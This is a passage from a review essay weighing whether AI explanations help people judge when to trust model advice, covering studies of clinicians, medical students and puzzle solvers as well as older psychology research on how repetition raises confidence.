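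In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their own default explanations in a less confident or more confident tone. The reasons stayed largely the same, but after the same matching procedure the AUC was higher than for the original explanations, at 0.68 rather than 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 rather than 0.60 for PaLM2. The change in tone alone seems to have been enough to produce this improvement. An explanation can therefore help people judge when to be sure even if it contains no useful reasons, as long as it conveys how sure the system is.

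Judging the model's answers better didn't help participants answer more accurately. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time on those questions. They could often tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know which one to choose instead. This is still a success for calibration, because a person who knows that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask someone else.

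### Dermatologists and melanoma

Experts are a fairer test because they can check the reasons themselves. Chanda and colleagues worked with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, and built a system meant to close the interpretability gap. It looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as gray patterns or thick branching lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two from its melanoma list. The explanation names and outlines each feature, so a dermatologist can check whether it is there.

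The study ran in three phases in 2022. In the first, clinicians diagnosed 15 images of melanomas and ordinary moles on their own, rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and marked the features behind each diagnosis. In the second, they also saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third, they saw its explanation as well.

Predictions raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, but this further increase was not significant (p = 0.34). The study is best known for finding that confidence was 12.25% higher with explanations than with predictions alone.

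The average ratings that Chanda and colleagues report work out to about 7.52 in the second phase and 7.78 in the third, an increase of only 3.5%. The larger figure probably comes from averaging the percentage change on each image. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 (100%) and another falls from 8 to 4 (50%), the average change is a 25% increase, even though the mean rating is the same. The researchers also treated all 1,714 pairs of ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

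The order of the phases is a more basic problem. Every clinician saw predictions before explanations, and nearly all of them diagnosed the same lesions three times. The researchers left at least two weeks between phases and didn't tell the clinicians that the images were the same, which would have made particular moles harder to remember. But the clinicians could still have grown used to the rating scale, this kind of task or working with the system, any of which could raise confidence by a quarter of a point.

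If the explanations had helped the clinicians tell the system's right diagnoses from its wrong ones, the clinicians should have agreed with fewer of the wrong ones afterward. They agreed with 63.0% of the wrong diagnoses before seeing explanations and 67.9% after, though the increase was not significant (p = 0.126). The paper doesn't report whether confidence rose more on right diagnoses than on wrong ones, but the researchers have published the clinicians' responses, so someone else could work it out.

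Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin lesions under magnification, tended to gain more accuracy from the system's explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2). One would expect this if explanations help only people who can check them. Clinicians also reacted to what the explanations contained. When they and the system both diagnosed melanoma, they trusted the system more if it named the same features they had marked in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). The correlation was only 0.09 across all diagnoses on which they agreed, and there was none in the second phase, when they hadn't yet seen the system's reasons.

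So the clinicians were reading the explanations, at least for melanomas. But an explanation can agree with a clinician's reasoning when both are wrong. A dermatologist who misreads a mole will be reassured when the system misreads it in the same way, though this is when they most need a warning.

### Reasons or stated certainty

The third phase of the melanoma study introduced reasons, but the display also described the evidence for each feature as strong or weak. Any benefit could therefore have come from learning the system's reasons or from learning how sure it was.

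In this case, the system's stated certainty seems to have had little effect on clinicians' confidence. Average confidence rose from 7.54 to 7.82 on cases the system labeled certain and from 7.47 to 7.69 on those it labeled uncertain. If clinicians had used the labels to judge when to be sure, their confidence should have stayed flat or fallen on the uncertain cases. The similar increases look more like a general rise in confidence than better judgment.

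People can respond strongly to such labels when they have nothing else to go on. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and then gave a final answer. The advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, but no explanation.

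The confidence label was a good guide on eight puzzles, where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. It was misleading on seven and in the middle on five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the label was a good guide, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. Misleading labels led people to follow wrong advice marked as high confidence and to reject right advice marked as low confidence.

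This supports Fregosi and colleagues' view that AI systems need well-calibrated confidence scores, but it doesn't show that people can recognize a well-calibrated score. Anyone who follows confident advice and ignores the rest will do well on the first set of puzzles and badly on the second. The researchers suggest that participants did sense the difference, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label was a good guide (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4). But participants also rated confident advice higher in general, so the gap may only reflect how many confident labels each set contained. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty, as the researchers acknowledge.

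The experiment also provides little evidence about users' own confidence. Participants rated it before and after the advice, but the researchers used those ratings only as part of a measure of reliance. They did show that a single phrase about the system's certainty, without any reasons, can change people's answers a great deal. Researchers who add reasons and stated certainty together therefore can't attribute any effect to the reasons.

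*Why not both?* (2025) separates the two more cleanly. The researchers randomly assigned 112 people to four groups and asked them to predict whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year. The first group saw the model's prediction, and the second also saw the probability the model assigned to that prediction. The third group was also told how often the model correctly identified high and low earners. The fourth group had all of this plus charts showing how much each factor, such as age or occupation, influenced the prediction.

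The charts taught people about the model. When asked which factor mattered most for a particular person, 64.3% of those who had seen charts answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. But the charts didn't improve accuracy beyond what the probabilities had achieved. They also didn't make people significantly better at saying whether a given prediction was wrong, though the test had only two questions on this.

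One result favors explanations. People who saw the charts trusted the model 12.3% more when it was sure than when it was unsure, compared with 9.58% for those who saw only the probability. In the group that had error rates but no charts, the difference was not significant. The researchers think the charts let people look past the general error rates and judge each case. That may be right, but trust in the model isn't the same as confidence in one's own answer. The people in the chart group had also passed a short quiz on reading charts, which nobody else had to take, so they may just have been more careful.

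*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports how confident 208 people were in their own decisions. They were divided into three groups, and average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was almost identical across them. It was 5.70 in the group that saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, 5.78 in the group that saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and 5.78 in the group that saw no explanation. People were clearly more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, whatever explanation they saw.

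They were also slightly more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.22 points with explanations of the verdict, 0.16 with no explanation and 0.04 with explanations of uncertainty. If explanations help people judge when to be sure, the benefit here was at most 0.06 points, the gain from explaining the verdict over giving no explanation.

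## The case that explanations reassure people whatever they say

On the rival view, people become surer simply because there is an explanation. The reasons look sensible, and the user feels surer without checking them. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, express this as a formula, which in simplified form is:

odds that the prediction is right, after = odds before × e^(λq)

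Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily the user is swayed. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with e^(λq) in place of R/W. But if a language model writes equally convincing explanations for right and wrong predictions, R/W is 1 and the user's odds shouldn't change. A user who starts out 80% sure and still multiplies the odds by 1.5 ends up 86% sure, whether or not the prediction is right.

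If this view is correct, explanations should raise users' confidence in the AI's right and wrong answers alike. Users should follow more of its mistakes as well as more of its good advice, and an empty explanation should reassure them about as much as a real one.

### Fluency, effort and the feeling of understanding

Explanations may reassure people partly because they are smoothly written. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated version of the same study, Khanna and colleagues contrast AI advice with advice between people. They cite Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), who found that explanations helped accurate information spread from person to person, mainly because rich explanations of right answers were especially persuasive. A thin or hesitant explanation from a colleague can therefore be a useful warning, but a language model's wrong answers may carry no such warning, so people who judge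 them the same way would miss the mistake.

An AI's apparent effort may also reassure people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) suggests that an agent gains credibility just by being willing to discuss a topic, even if it offers no logical argument. This might partly explain why, in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers.

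The third possible source is a feeling of understanding. Psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people think they know how everyday things such as zippers work until someone asks them to explain the mechanism in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) connects this "illusion of explanatory depth" to a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which people who had seen an AI system's explanations felt they understood it but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after the test.

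*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) notes that even a scientifically accurate video can lead learners to overestimate how much they have understood. People may also misjudge what kind of explanation they are reading. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, believed ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Users have no reliable way to check this, and other research has found that such accounts are often unfaithful.

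Text from a language model can make people feel that they understand more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured how well people thought they understood charts about AI predictions, with and without a written explanation. The two charts with the lowest ratings, 3.11 and 3.37, also had the largest gains, 0.41 and 0.53 points. Chance may account for part of that pattern, because a chart that happens to get a low first rating will tend to show a larger gain. People can also feel that they understand a chart and still be unsure of their answer on a particular case, so explanations might raise confidence by making people feel that they understand more, but these findings don't show that they do.

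### Confidence without accuracy on visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues measured confidence directly. In the first of their three studies, 27 master's students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid from eight options. They answered each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 three times, first before seeing any AI output, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap in one half of the study and a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other.

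| | Before the prediction | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction improved accuracy but not confidence, and the explanation raised confidence but not accuracy. The researchers used Friedman tests, which rank each person's results at the three stages and check for a consistent order, and found significant differences in both accuracy (p < 0.001) and confidence (p = 0.029). In follow-up tests, accuracy rose after the prediction (p < 0.001) but not after the explanation (p = 0.960), while confidence rose after the explanation (p = 0.010).

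On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between people's orderings was 0.70 for accuracy but only 0.13 for confidence. So nearly everyone benefited from the predictions, but people's confidence changed in quite different ways.

This study has two advantages over the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues. The reported statistics imply that each participant counted once in the tests, so one very relaxed person could not have produced the result. Participants also went through all three stages on every puzzle, so they had done the same number of earlier puzzles at the second rating as at the third. Growing used to the task over the session therefore can't explain the difference between those ratings.

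However, every participant saw an explanation before giving the third rating, which was also their third look at the puzzle. People might feel surer after any further chance to reconsider, especially if the AI has just disagreed with them. Disagreements were common because each half of the study continued until the AI had disagreed with the participant's first answer four times or the participant had finished eight puzzles. These disagreements may have lowered confidence at the second stage, and some of the later rise could be a recovery that would have happened without the explanation.

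The published results also don't show whether confidence rose as much on wrong answers as on right ones, although the researchers have released the data needed to check. The researchers report accuracy on the 206 puzzles where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which was not a significant change. The explanations evidently didn't help participants much to tell good predictions from bad ones.

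Participants who rated their confidence in their first answer 1 switched to the AI's conflicting answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who rated it 5. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who become too confident will be harder to correct.

### Law-test questions

In the second study, Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 students to work on similar puzzles alone or with AI help shown in one of four displays. Students got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help, with no significant differences among the displays. When the AI was wrong, students who saw written explanations chose the right answer on only 16.2% of puzzles, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option. The explanations may have reassured students, but the difference across displays wasn't quite significant (p = 0.055), and the two groups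 saw predictions from different models on separately selected puzzles. Students also rated the probabilities alone higher for trust on average (4.54 out of 5, against 3.95 for written explanations), though not significantly.

The third study's results were very different. Eighty students answered ten questions from the law-school admission test, and the AI was right on six of them.

| | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Right answers overall |
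|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With explanations by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With explanations by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A student "recovered" by rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations recovered more often than those who saw only predictions, on 38 of 80 occasions compared with 22. Reassurance alone should have had the opposite effect, because people who are surer of the AI will accept more of its wrong answers. Someone who followed the AI every time would get 60% right, so the content of the explanations must have helped to produce 72.5%.

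The researchers suggest that written arguments suit verbal questions better than visual ones. The explanations also differed. Claude was prompted to explain the best choice for each visual puzzle, while ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two on each of the four choices for each law question. Students could therefore compare the options instead of reading a case for one of them, much like the people in Palod and colleagues' experiment who saw arguments on both sides.

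These results limit the view that content doesn't matter, but they don't refute it for confidence, because the study measured understanding, clarity and trust but not students' confidence in their answers. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, and they may have felt surer about those answers too. Each group also had only 20 students, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one set may be a copying error.

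### Medical students who became surer of wrong diagnoses

Khanna and colleagues did measure confidence when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They gave 257 medical students 15 exam cases, each with five possible answers. For each case, the students divided 100% among the options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided it again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive advice with or without explanations, and as either a single recommendation or a set of probabilities. They paid students according to a rule similar to the Brier score, which gave students a reason to report their true beliefs.

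Accuracy in this study is the probability a student assigned to the correct diagnosis. Confidence is the sum of the squares of all five probabilities. It ranges from 0.2, when a student gives every option 20%, to 1, when a student is certain of one option. Putting 95% on one option gives a score of about 0.90.

| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
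|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | 0.890 | 0.922 |
| AI wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | 0.840 | 0.886 |

In the December 2025 version, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The reported net gain of 3.3 points is consistent with those figures. *AI Transparency Paradox* gives 4.3 and 4.6 points instead, with a net gain of 3.2 points that doesn't follow from them.

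Students' confidence rose whether the AI was right or wrong, as the reassurance view predicts. Khanna and colleagues emphasize that it rose more when the AI was wrong, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of that. The rise on wrong advice matters even if it was no larger, because students who could use the explanations to spot mistakes should have become less confident.

Explanations did the most harm to students whose own first diagnosis was right. After wrong advice, these students gave that diagnosis a probability of 35.7% without explanations and 21.3% with them. Explanations also did more harm when the AI gave probabilities (a loss of 6.6 points) than when it gave a single recommendation (3.1 points), although this difference could be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that telling students how uncertain the AI was protected them from a persuasive explanation.

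However, explanations did not make the students more overconfident on average. If someone's probabilities are calibrated, the options they give probability p are correct a fraction p of the time, so the average probability they give the correct option should equal the average sum of their squared probabilities. Across all cases, the students' confidence, measured by that sum, averaged 0.88 without explanations, while the probability they gave the correct diagnosis averaged only 0.68. With explanations, the figures were 0.91 and 0.71. Confidence and accuracy rose by about the same amount, so students were overconfident by about 20 percentage points either way.

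The students' Brier scores, summed over the five options, even improved slightly, from about 0.52 to 0.49. Indiscriminate reassurance can improve scores when the AI is usually right. If explanations had the same effects with a less accurate system, students' scores would worsen if its accuracy fell below about 60%.

Other medical studies suggest that novices are especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, correct ones did not significantly improve it, and students' confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with primary care physicians on skin conditions. Explanations from a language model made lay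 people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced physicians benefited either way. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the study's lead author, who warned that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the easiest for it to mislead.

None of this shows that the content of an explanation is irrelevant. A medical student who reads a plausible but mistaken argument for a diagnosis may be persuaded by the argument itself. Researchers need to test an explanation that contains no argument to find out whether the presence of an explanation is enough to reassure people.

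### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives no useful information about the case. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. For a small request, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked about as well as a real one. For a larger request, it worked no better than giving no reason. The psychologists concluded that people examine a reason only when something prompts them to. If so, empty explanations might have less effect on important decisions.

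Researchers can compare AI users who see no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. If both kinds of explanation raise confidence equally, the increase comes from the presence of an explanation, whereas an increase with only the real ones comes from their content. The placebic explanations should match the real ones in length and style, since people may respond to those features as well.

Shymanski and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, but in neither did they ask people how confident they were in their answers. In the first, online workers practiced chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. When a worker made a wrong move, the assistant recommended a better one. One group got no explanation, another got a placebic one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

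People given useful explanations scored higher on the test than those given placebic ones (p = 0.024). The researchers had expected people to be more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none, but satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups. They think the display may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. Their suggestion that placebic explanations gave people confidence is a guess based on that group's scores, which were good in practice and then bad on the test.

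In the second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. After each practice answer, participants saw the correct age. Some also saw a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", while others learned that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

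| | No explanation | Placebic | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Useful explanations again beat placebic ones (p = 0.0025), yet both groups were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is the result people usually cite as evidence that users find empty explanations as good as real ones. But people who had seen no explanation didn't answer the questions about the assistant, so the result can't show that an empty explanation satisfies people more than no explanation does.

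All three groups rated the practice section, using statements such as "I was well equipped to tackle the test section". This is the closest either experiment came to measuring confidence. Placebic explanations did not significantly change the ratings compared with no explanations (p = 0.61), and people who made smaller errors tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error). But participants gave these ratings after the test, and they rated their preparation as a whole. They also saw explanations only after answering, whereas someone using AI advice normally sees the explanation while deciding.

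Earlier experiments had mixed results, as Shymanski and colleagues summarize them. Eiband and colleagues found in a small study of a nutrition app that placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones. Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier. But Liu found that they increased trust and reduced uncertainty only when people thought the explanation came from a human, and Nourani and colleagues found that people responded differently to meaningful and meaningless heatmaps. Most of these studies measured trust or agreement, not people's confidence in their own answers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that real explanations and text written for a different case raised confidence by similar amounts, but its judges were language models, so this is not evidence about people.

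### When explanations do not raise confidence

If any explanation were enough to reassure people, confidence should rise in nearly every study. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, concludes that explanations consistently make clinicians feel more secure. But several recent experiments in other fields found no such increase. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, confidence was almost the same with and without explanations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, found no significant differences in average confidence, which was 16.36 with AI advice alone, 16.46 with explanations about fairness, and 16.60 when people decided without AI.

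*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* is harder to reconcile with the reassurance view, because participants accepted no more advice when it came with explanations and were no more confident in their decisions, even though they looked at the explanations and said they valued them. Four participants linked the explanations to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. The researchers compare the way people engaged with the explanations to a placebic effect, but that effect seems to have been limited to what people said about the tool. The study was small and could have missed a modest rise in acceptance or confidence, so it doesn't rule out reassurance.

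Confidence can also rise for good reason. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people saw a language model's answer to a question and predicted how it would answer an altered version. Those who also saw the model's explanation were more confident and more accurate.

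## The case that confidence grows because the task is repeated

In many studies, including the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, participants see the explanations last, after they have practiced the task and sometimes after they have seen the same cases. If repetition alone raises confidence, researchers may be crediting explanations with a rise that would have happened without them.

Psychologists have studied repeated judgment for decades, mostly without AI or explanations, so their experiments show what repetition can do alone. Repetition usually raises confidence. It can do so in several ways, so the size of the increase depends on what people repeat.

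### Four ways repetition could raise confidence

**Skill.** People may get better at the task, even if nobody tells them which answers were right, and then they ought to become surer.

An unfamiliar screen and rating scale can make people hesitant at first, and their confidence rises as they get used to them. This rise would also appear on cases they have never seen, and it would be about the same for right and wrong answers.

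When people see the same case again, an answer comes to mind more easily, and they may take that ease as a sign that the answer is right.

A clinician who answers "24 weeks" a second time may treat the agreement as confirmation, or may just want to appear consistent. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, a 2021 paper on visual judgments, links people's confidence to how reliably they would give the same answer again.

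Agreeing with your own earlier judgment can be good evidence that you are right. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and judges one case twice, independently. If the two judgments agree, the probability that they are right is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. But if the person remembers the first answer and repeats it, the probability is still 70%. People who can't tell a new judgment from a remembered one will become too confident.

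### One patient judged four times

The best-known experiment on growing confidence is from 1965. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, a real patient's life story in four installments. After each installment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient's behavior and attitudes and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right on average.

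| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 26% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 33% | 39% | 46% | 53% |

The judges' accuracy barely improved, but their overconfidence grew from about 7 percentage points at the start to 25 at the end. By then, they thought they were right about half the time.

The experiment cannot show whether repetition made the judges more confident, because they also learned more about the patient at each stage. By stage 4 they had read the whole life story and were answering the questions for the fourth time. Either could have made them more confident, and the experiment had no group that answered four times without new information.

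Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three later studies in which people who received more relevant information gained more confidence than accuracy. They think people fail to allow for how little of the extra information they can use. An AI explanation is also extra information, so this finding supports the reassurance view as much as it weakens the case for repetition.

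Experience can raise confidence too. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance*, Paese (1988) had 278 men use baseball statistics to predict the overall performance of 50 to 100 professional players, without feedback on their predictions. The men's confidence rose with experience, while their accuracy rose under some conditions and stayed the same under others. The amount of information had only small effects on confidence, although the test for this had low statistical power. Because the men judged so many players, memory of one particular case is unlikely to explain the rise in confidence.

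Paese had expected experience to raise confidence because people get better at thinking of evidence for their own judgments. They would then feel surer without having learned anything about when they are wrong. Contrary to expectations, the men were least confident after they had made decisions based on their judgments, which suggests that committing to an answer does not always make people surer of it.

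### Meeting the same questions again

The effect is clearer when people repeatedly recall the same items. In a study from Odinot's doctoral thesis, *Eyewitness confidence* (2008), students watched a 20-minute video about events leading to a car accident and answered 30 open questions about it five weeks later. About half the students had already answered 15 of those questions twice, one week and three weeks after the video. The table gives the average number of details students recalled per 15 questions in the final session, and their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

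| | Questions asked twice before | New questions, same people | New questions, people with no earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right details | 22.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Wrong details | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Confidence in right details | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Confidence in wrong details | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Earlier questioning raised confidence by half a point on right and wrong details alike. Some rise in average confidence was justified, because 74% of the details people gave in answer to repeated questions were right, compared with 70% for new questions. But the rise for wrong details was not justified. People were a full point more confident in right details than in wrong ones for both repeated and new questions, so repetition didn't make their confidence much better at distinguishing right details from wrong ones.

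The design rules out some other explanations. Students rated their confidence only in the last session, so they weren't getting used to the scale or trying to match an earlier rating. In that session, the same students were surer about the repeated questions than about the new ones, so general comfort with the task can't explain the difference. Odinot favors the explanation that an answer feels more certain when it comes to mind easily, and earlier questioning makes both true and false memories come more easily. The design can't rule out that students remembered their earlier answers and trusted them for that reason.

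The effect may be smaller for people who use AI, because a clinician can look at the scan again, while a witness has only memory to go on. Still, clinicians who see the same images three times are more like these students than like people who judge new cases each time.

### Hearing the same claim again

Repetition also makes claims more believable. *The Reiteration Effect in Hindsight Bias* (Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1997) describes a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, people rated how likely 60 general-knowledge statements were to be true. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session and the other 40 were new each time. People became more confident in the repeated statements, both true and false.

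To measure the size of this "reiteration effect", Hertwig and colleagues turned to research on hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember one's earlier confidence after learning the answer. In these experiments, people rate statements, learn which are true, and then try to recall their original ratings. Learning that a statement is true pushes the recalled rating up, and learning that it is false pushes it down. Repetition pushes it up in both cases. If α is the effect of repetition and β the effect of learning the answer, then:

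change for true statements = α + β

change for false statements = α − β

α is half the sum of the two changes. For example, if recalled confidence is 8 points too high for true statements and 4 points too low for false ones, α is 2 and β is 6. Across 26 comparisons from nine studies, α averaged 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The studies also included statements whose answers people never learned, and these give a more direct estimate of α. Recalled confidence was higher than original confidence in 13 of 16 such comparisons, and the average difference across all 16 was 0.7 points.

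These figures probably understate the effect of repetition when people judge a statement afresh, because participants were trying to recall an old rating, and repetition could have no effect whenever they remembered it exactly. The model also assumes that learning "true" and learning "false" have equally large effects. Still, the researchers note that other experiments on repeated statements have also found small effects, with most of the increase after the first repetition.

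The reiteration effect comes from repeating assertions, and Hertwig and colleagues explicitly exclude repeated questions, so it doesn't apply to asking a sonographer twice how old a fetus is. But an AI prediction is an assertion, so the clinicians in the ultrasound study could have found "24 weeks" a little more believable when they saw it for the second time, in stage 3.

A reiteration effect of about one point in 100 could account for a good part of the rise in the clinicians' confidence in stage 3. Their average confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 1.5% of the scale's range. The comparison is rough, because belief in the AI's estimate isn't the same as confidence in one's own.

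Repetition can affect people's confidence in their own judgment more directly. In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) distinguish between how likely people think a claim is to be true and how sure they are of that judgment. They report that repeating a claim increases both, and that people become surer of their judgment whether or not the claim is true.

### A game played fifteen times

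To measure a pure practice effect, researchers need to remove the gain in skill and give people new items each time. Fox and colleagues developed a smartphone game that comes close to meeting these conditions. Players pick the image with more dots. In one part of the study, 120 unpaid volunteers played 15 sessions of 40 questions over eight weeks, usually about two days apart.

The dots appeared for only 0.3 seconds, so players had little to remember from one session to the next. The game also made the difference between the images smaller when players did well and larger when they did badly, which kept accuracy at roughly three right answers in four. If confidence rose steadily, it would be hard to explain the rise by better accuracy or memory of earlier answers, and familiarity with the task would be the most likely cause.

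Confidence rose only marginally, with a slope of 0.02 per session (p = 0.050). Players' estimates of their overall performance, made after each round, didn't change significantly (p = 0.727). By the end, players could tell apart images with a smaller difference in dots (p = 0.012), so they had improved at the task with little gain in confidence.

The published test statistic and standard error imply that the slope was closer to 0.016 before rounding. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.03 per session. Over 14 repeat sessions, a slope of 0.016 adds up to about 0.22. If the slope is in points on the rating scale, each additional session added less than 0.02 points. If it is in standard deviations, the increase in points was probably smaller, because players' average ratings in a related sample had a standard deviation of 0.67.

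An effect of this size would be too small to explain most of the increases in studies of AI users. Even the upper end of the game's confidence interval is only about half the rise in the last round of the ultrasound study, and the rise in the melanoma study was larger. The scales and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence against the idea that people become much more confident just by repeating a task once.

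Fox and colleagues found similar evidence in another part of the study, in which 52 people completed both the game and an older, longer version of the task. Those who did the older version first reached a harder level in the game (p = 0.008), so the practice had helped them, but the order made no significant difference to their average confidence.

Practice might matter more elsewhere. A straight line spreads the rise evenly over 15 sessions, but much of it could come in the first few, as it does with repeated statements. Studies of AI users typically have two or three rounds, which is when an early rise would show up. Judging dots is also simple, so players may have felt at ease almost immediately, while a clinician estimating age by eye from a fetal head has much more to get used to. The 120 volunteers also chose to play again and again, so they may not have been typical.

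The game also gave players harder images as they improved, whereas most studies of AI users keep the difficulty fixed. In those studies, people who improve will give more right answers and can reasonably feel surer. If the cases are the same each time, memory and consistency can add to the rise in confidence. The small slope is best read as an estimate of the rise that remains once the effects of skill and memory are largely removed, so a study that shows people the same scans three times could find a larger one.

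### When practice leaves people underconfident

The view that repetition makes people overconfident has an important exception. *Comparing Objective and Subjective Learning Curves* (Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan, 2002) brought together experiments in which people learned lists of word pairs. After studying each pair, people estimated the probability that they would recall the second word when shown the first. They then took a test and repeated the cycle with the same list.

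| Experiment | First cycle: predicted / recalled | Last cycle: predicted / recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two cycles (60 people) | 58% / 53% | 65% / 75% |
| Three cycles (32 people) | 59% / 50% | 75% / 85% |
| Four cycles, related words (24 people) | 65% / 67% | 86% / 95% |
| Four cycles, unrelated words (same 24 people) | 29% / 19% | 62% / 71% |

People mostly started out a little overconfident and always ended up underconfident. Koriat and colleagues call this the "underconfidence-with-practice effect". They found it whether or not people got feedback after each test answer, whether people or the researchers controlled the study time, and regardless of how many points people could earn for recalling a word.

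These results are consistent with the claim that repetition raises confidence, since predictions rose in every row, by as much as 33 percentage points for unrelated words. People became underconfident because their memory improved even faster. One explanation the researchers discuss is that people judge a pair mainly by how hard it looks and pay too little attention to how many times they have studied it.

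So the same rise in confidence can be too large or too small, depending on how much people have learned. The psychologists and students who read the patient's life story became more confident without justification, because they learned almost nothing that helped them answer the questions. The people learning word pairs improved by 22 to 52 percentage points, but their confidence rose by less.

Most studies of AI users are probably closer to the first situation. In the word-pair experiments, every new cycle showed people the correct pairs again, even in the condition without feedback on the test. A clinician who sees the same scans again without learning the true ages doesn't get that help. The students also predicted whether they would remember something later, while an AI user typically rates an answer they have just given. Koriat and colleagues contrast their finding with the overconfidence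 people usually show about answers they have already given.

Practice may also improve discrimination. In one experiment with two cycles, the correlation between predictions and recall rose from 0.58 on the first to 0.67 on the second. That increase wasn't significant (p = 0.13), but Koriat and colleagues cite several other studies that found a significant one. They attribute the improvement to people coming to rely less on how hard an item looks and more on their own experience of learning it.

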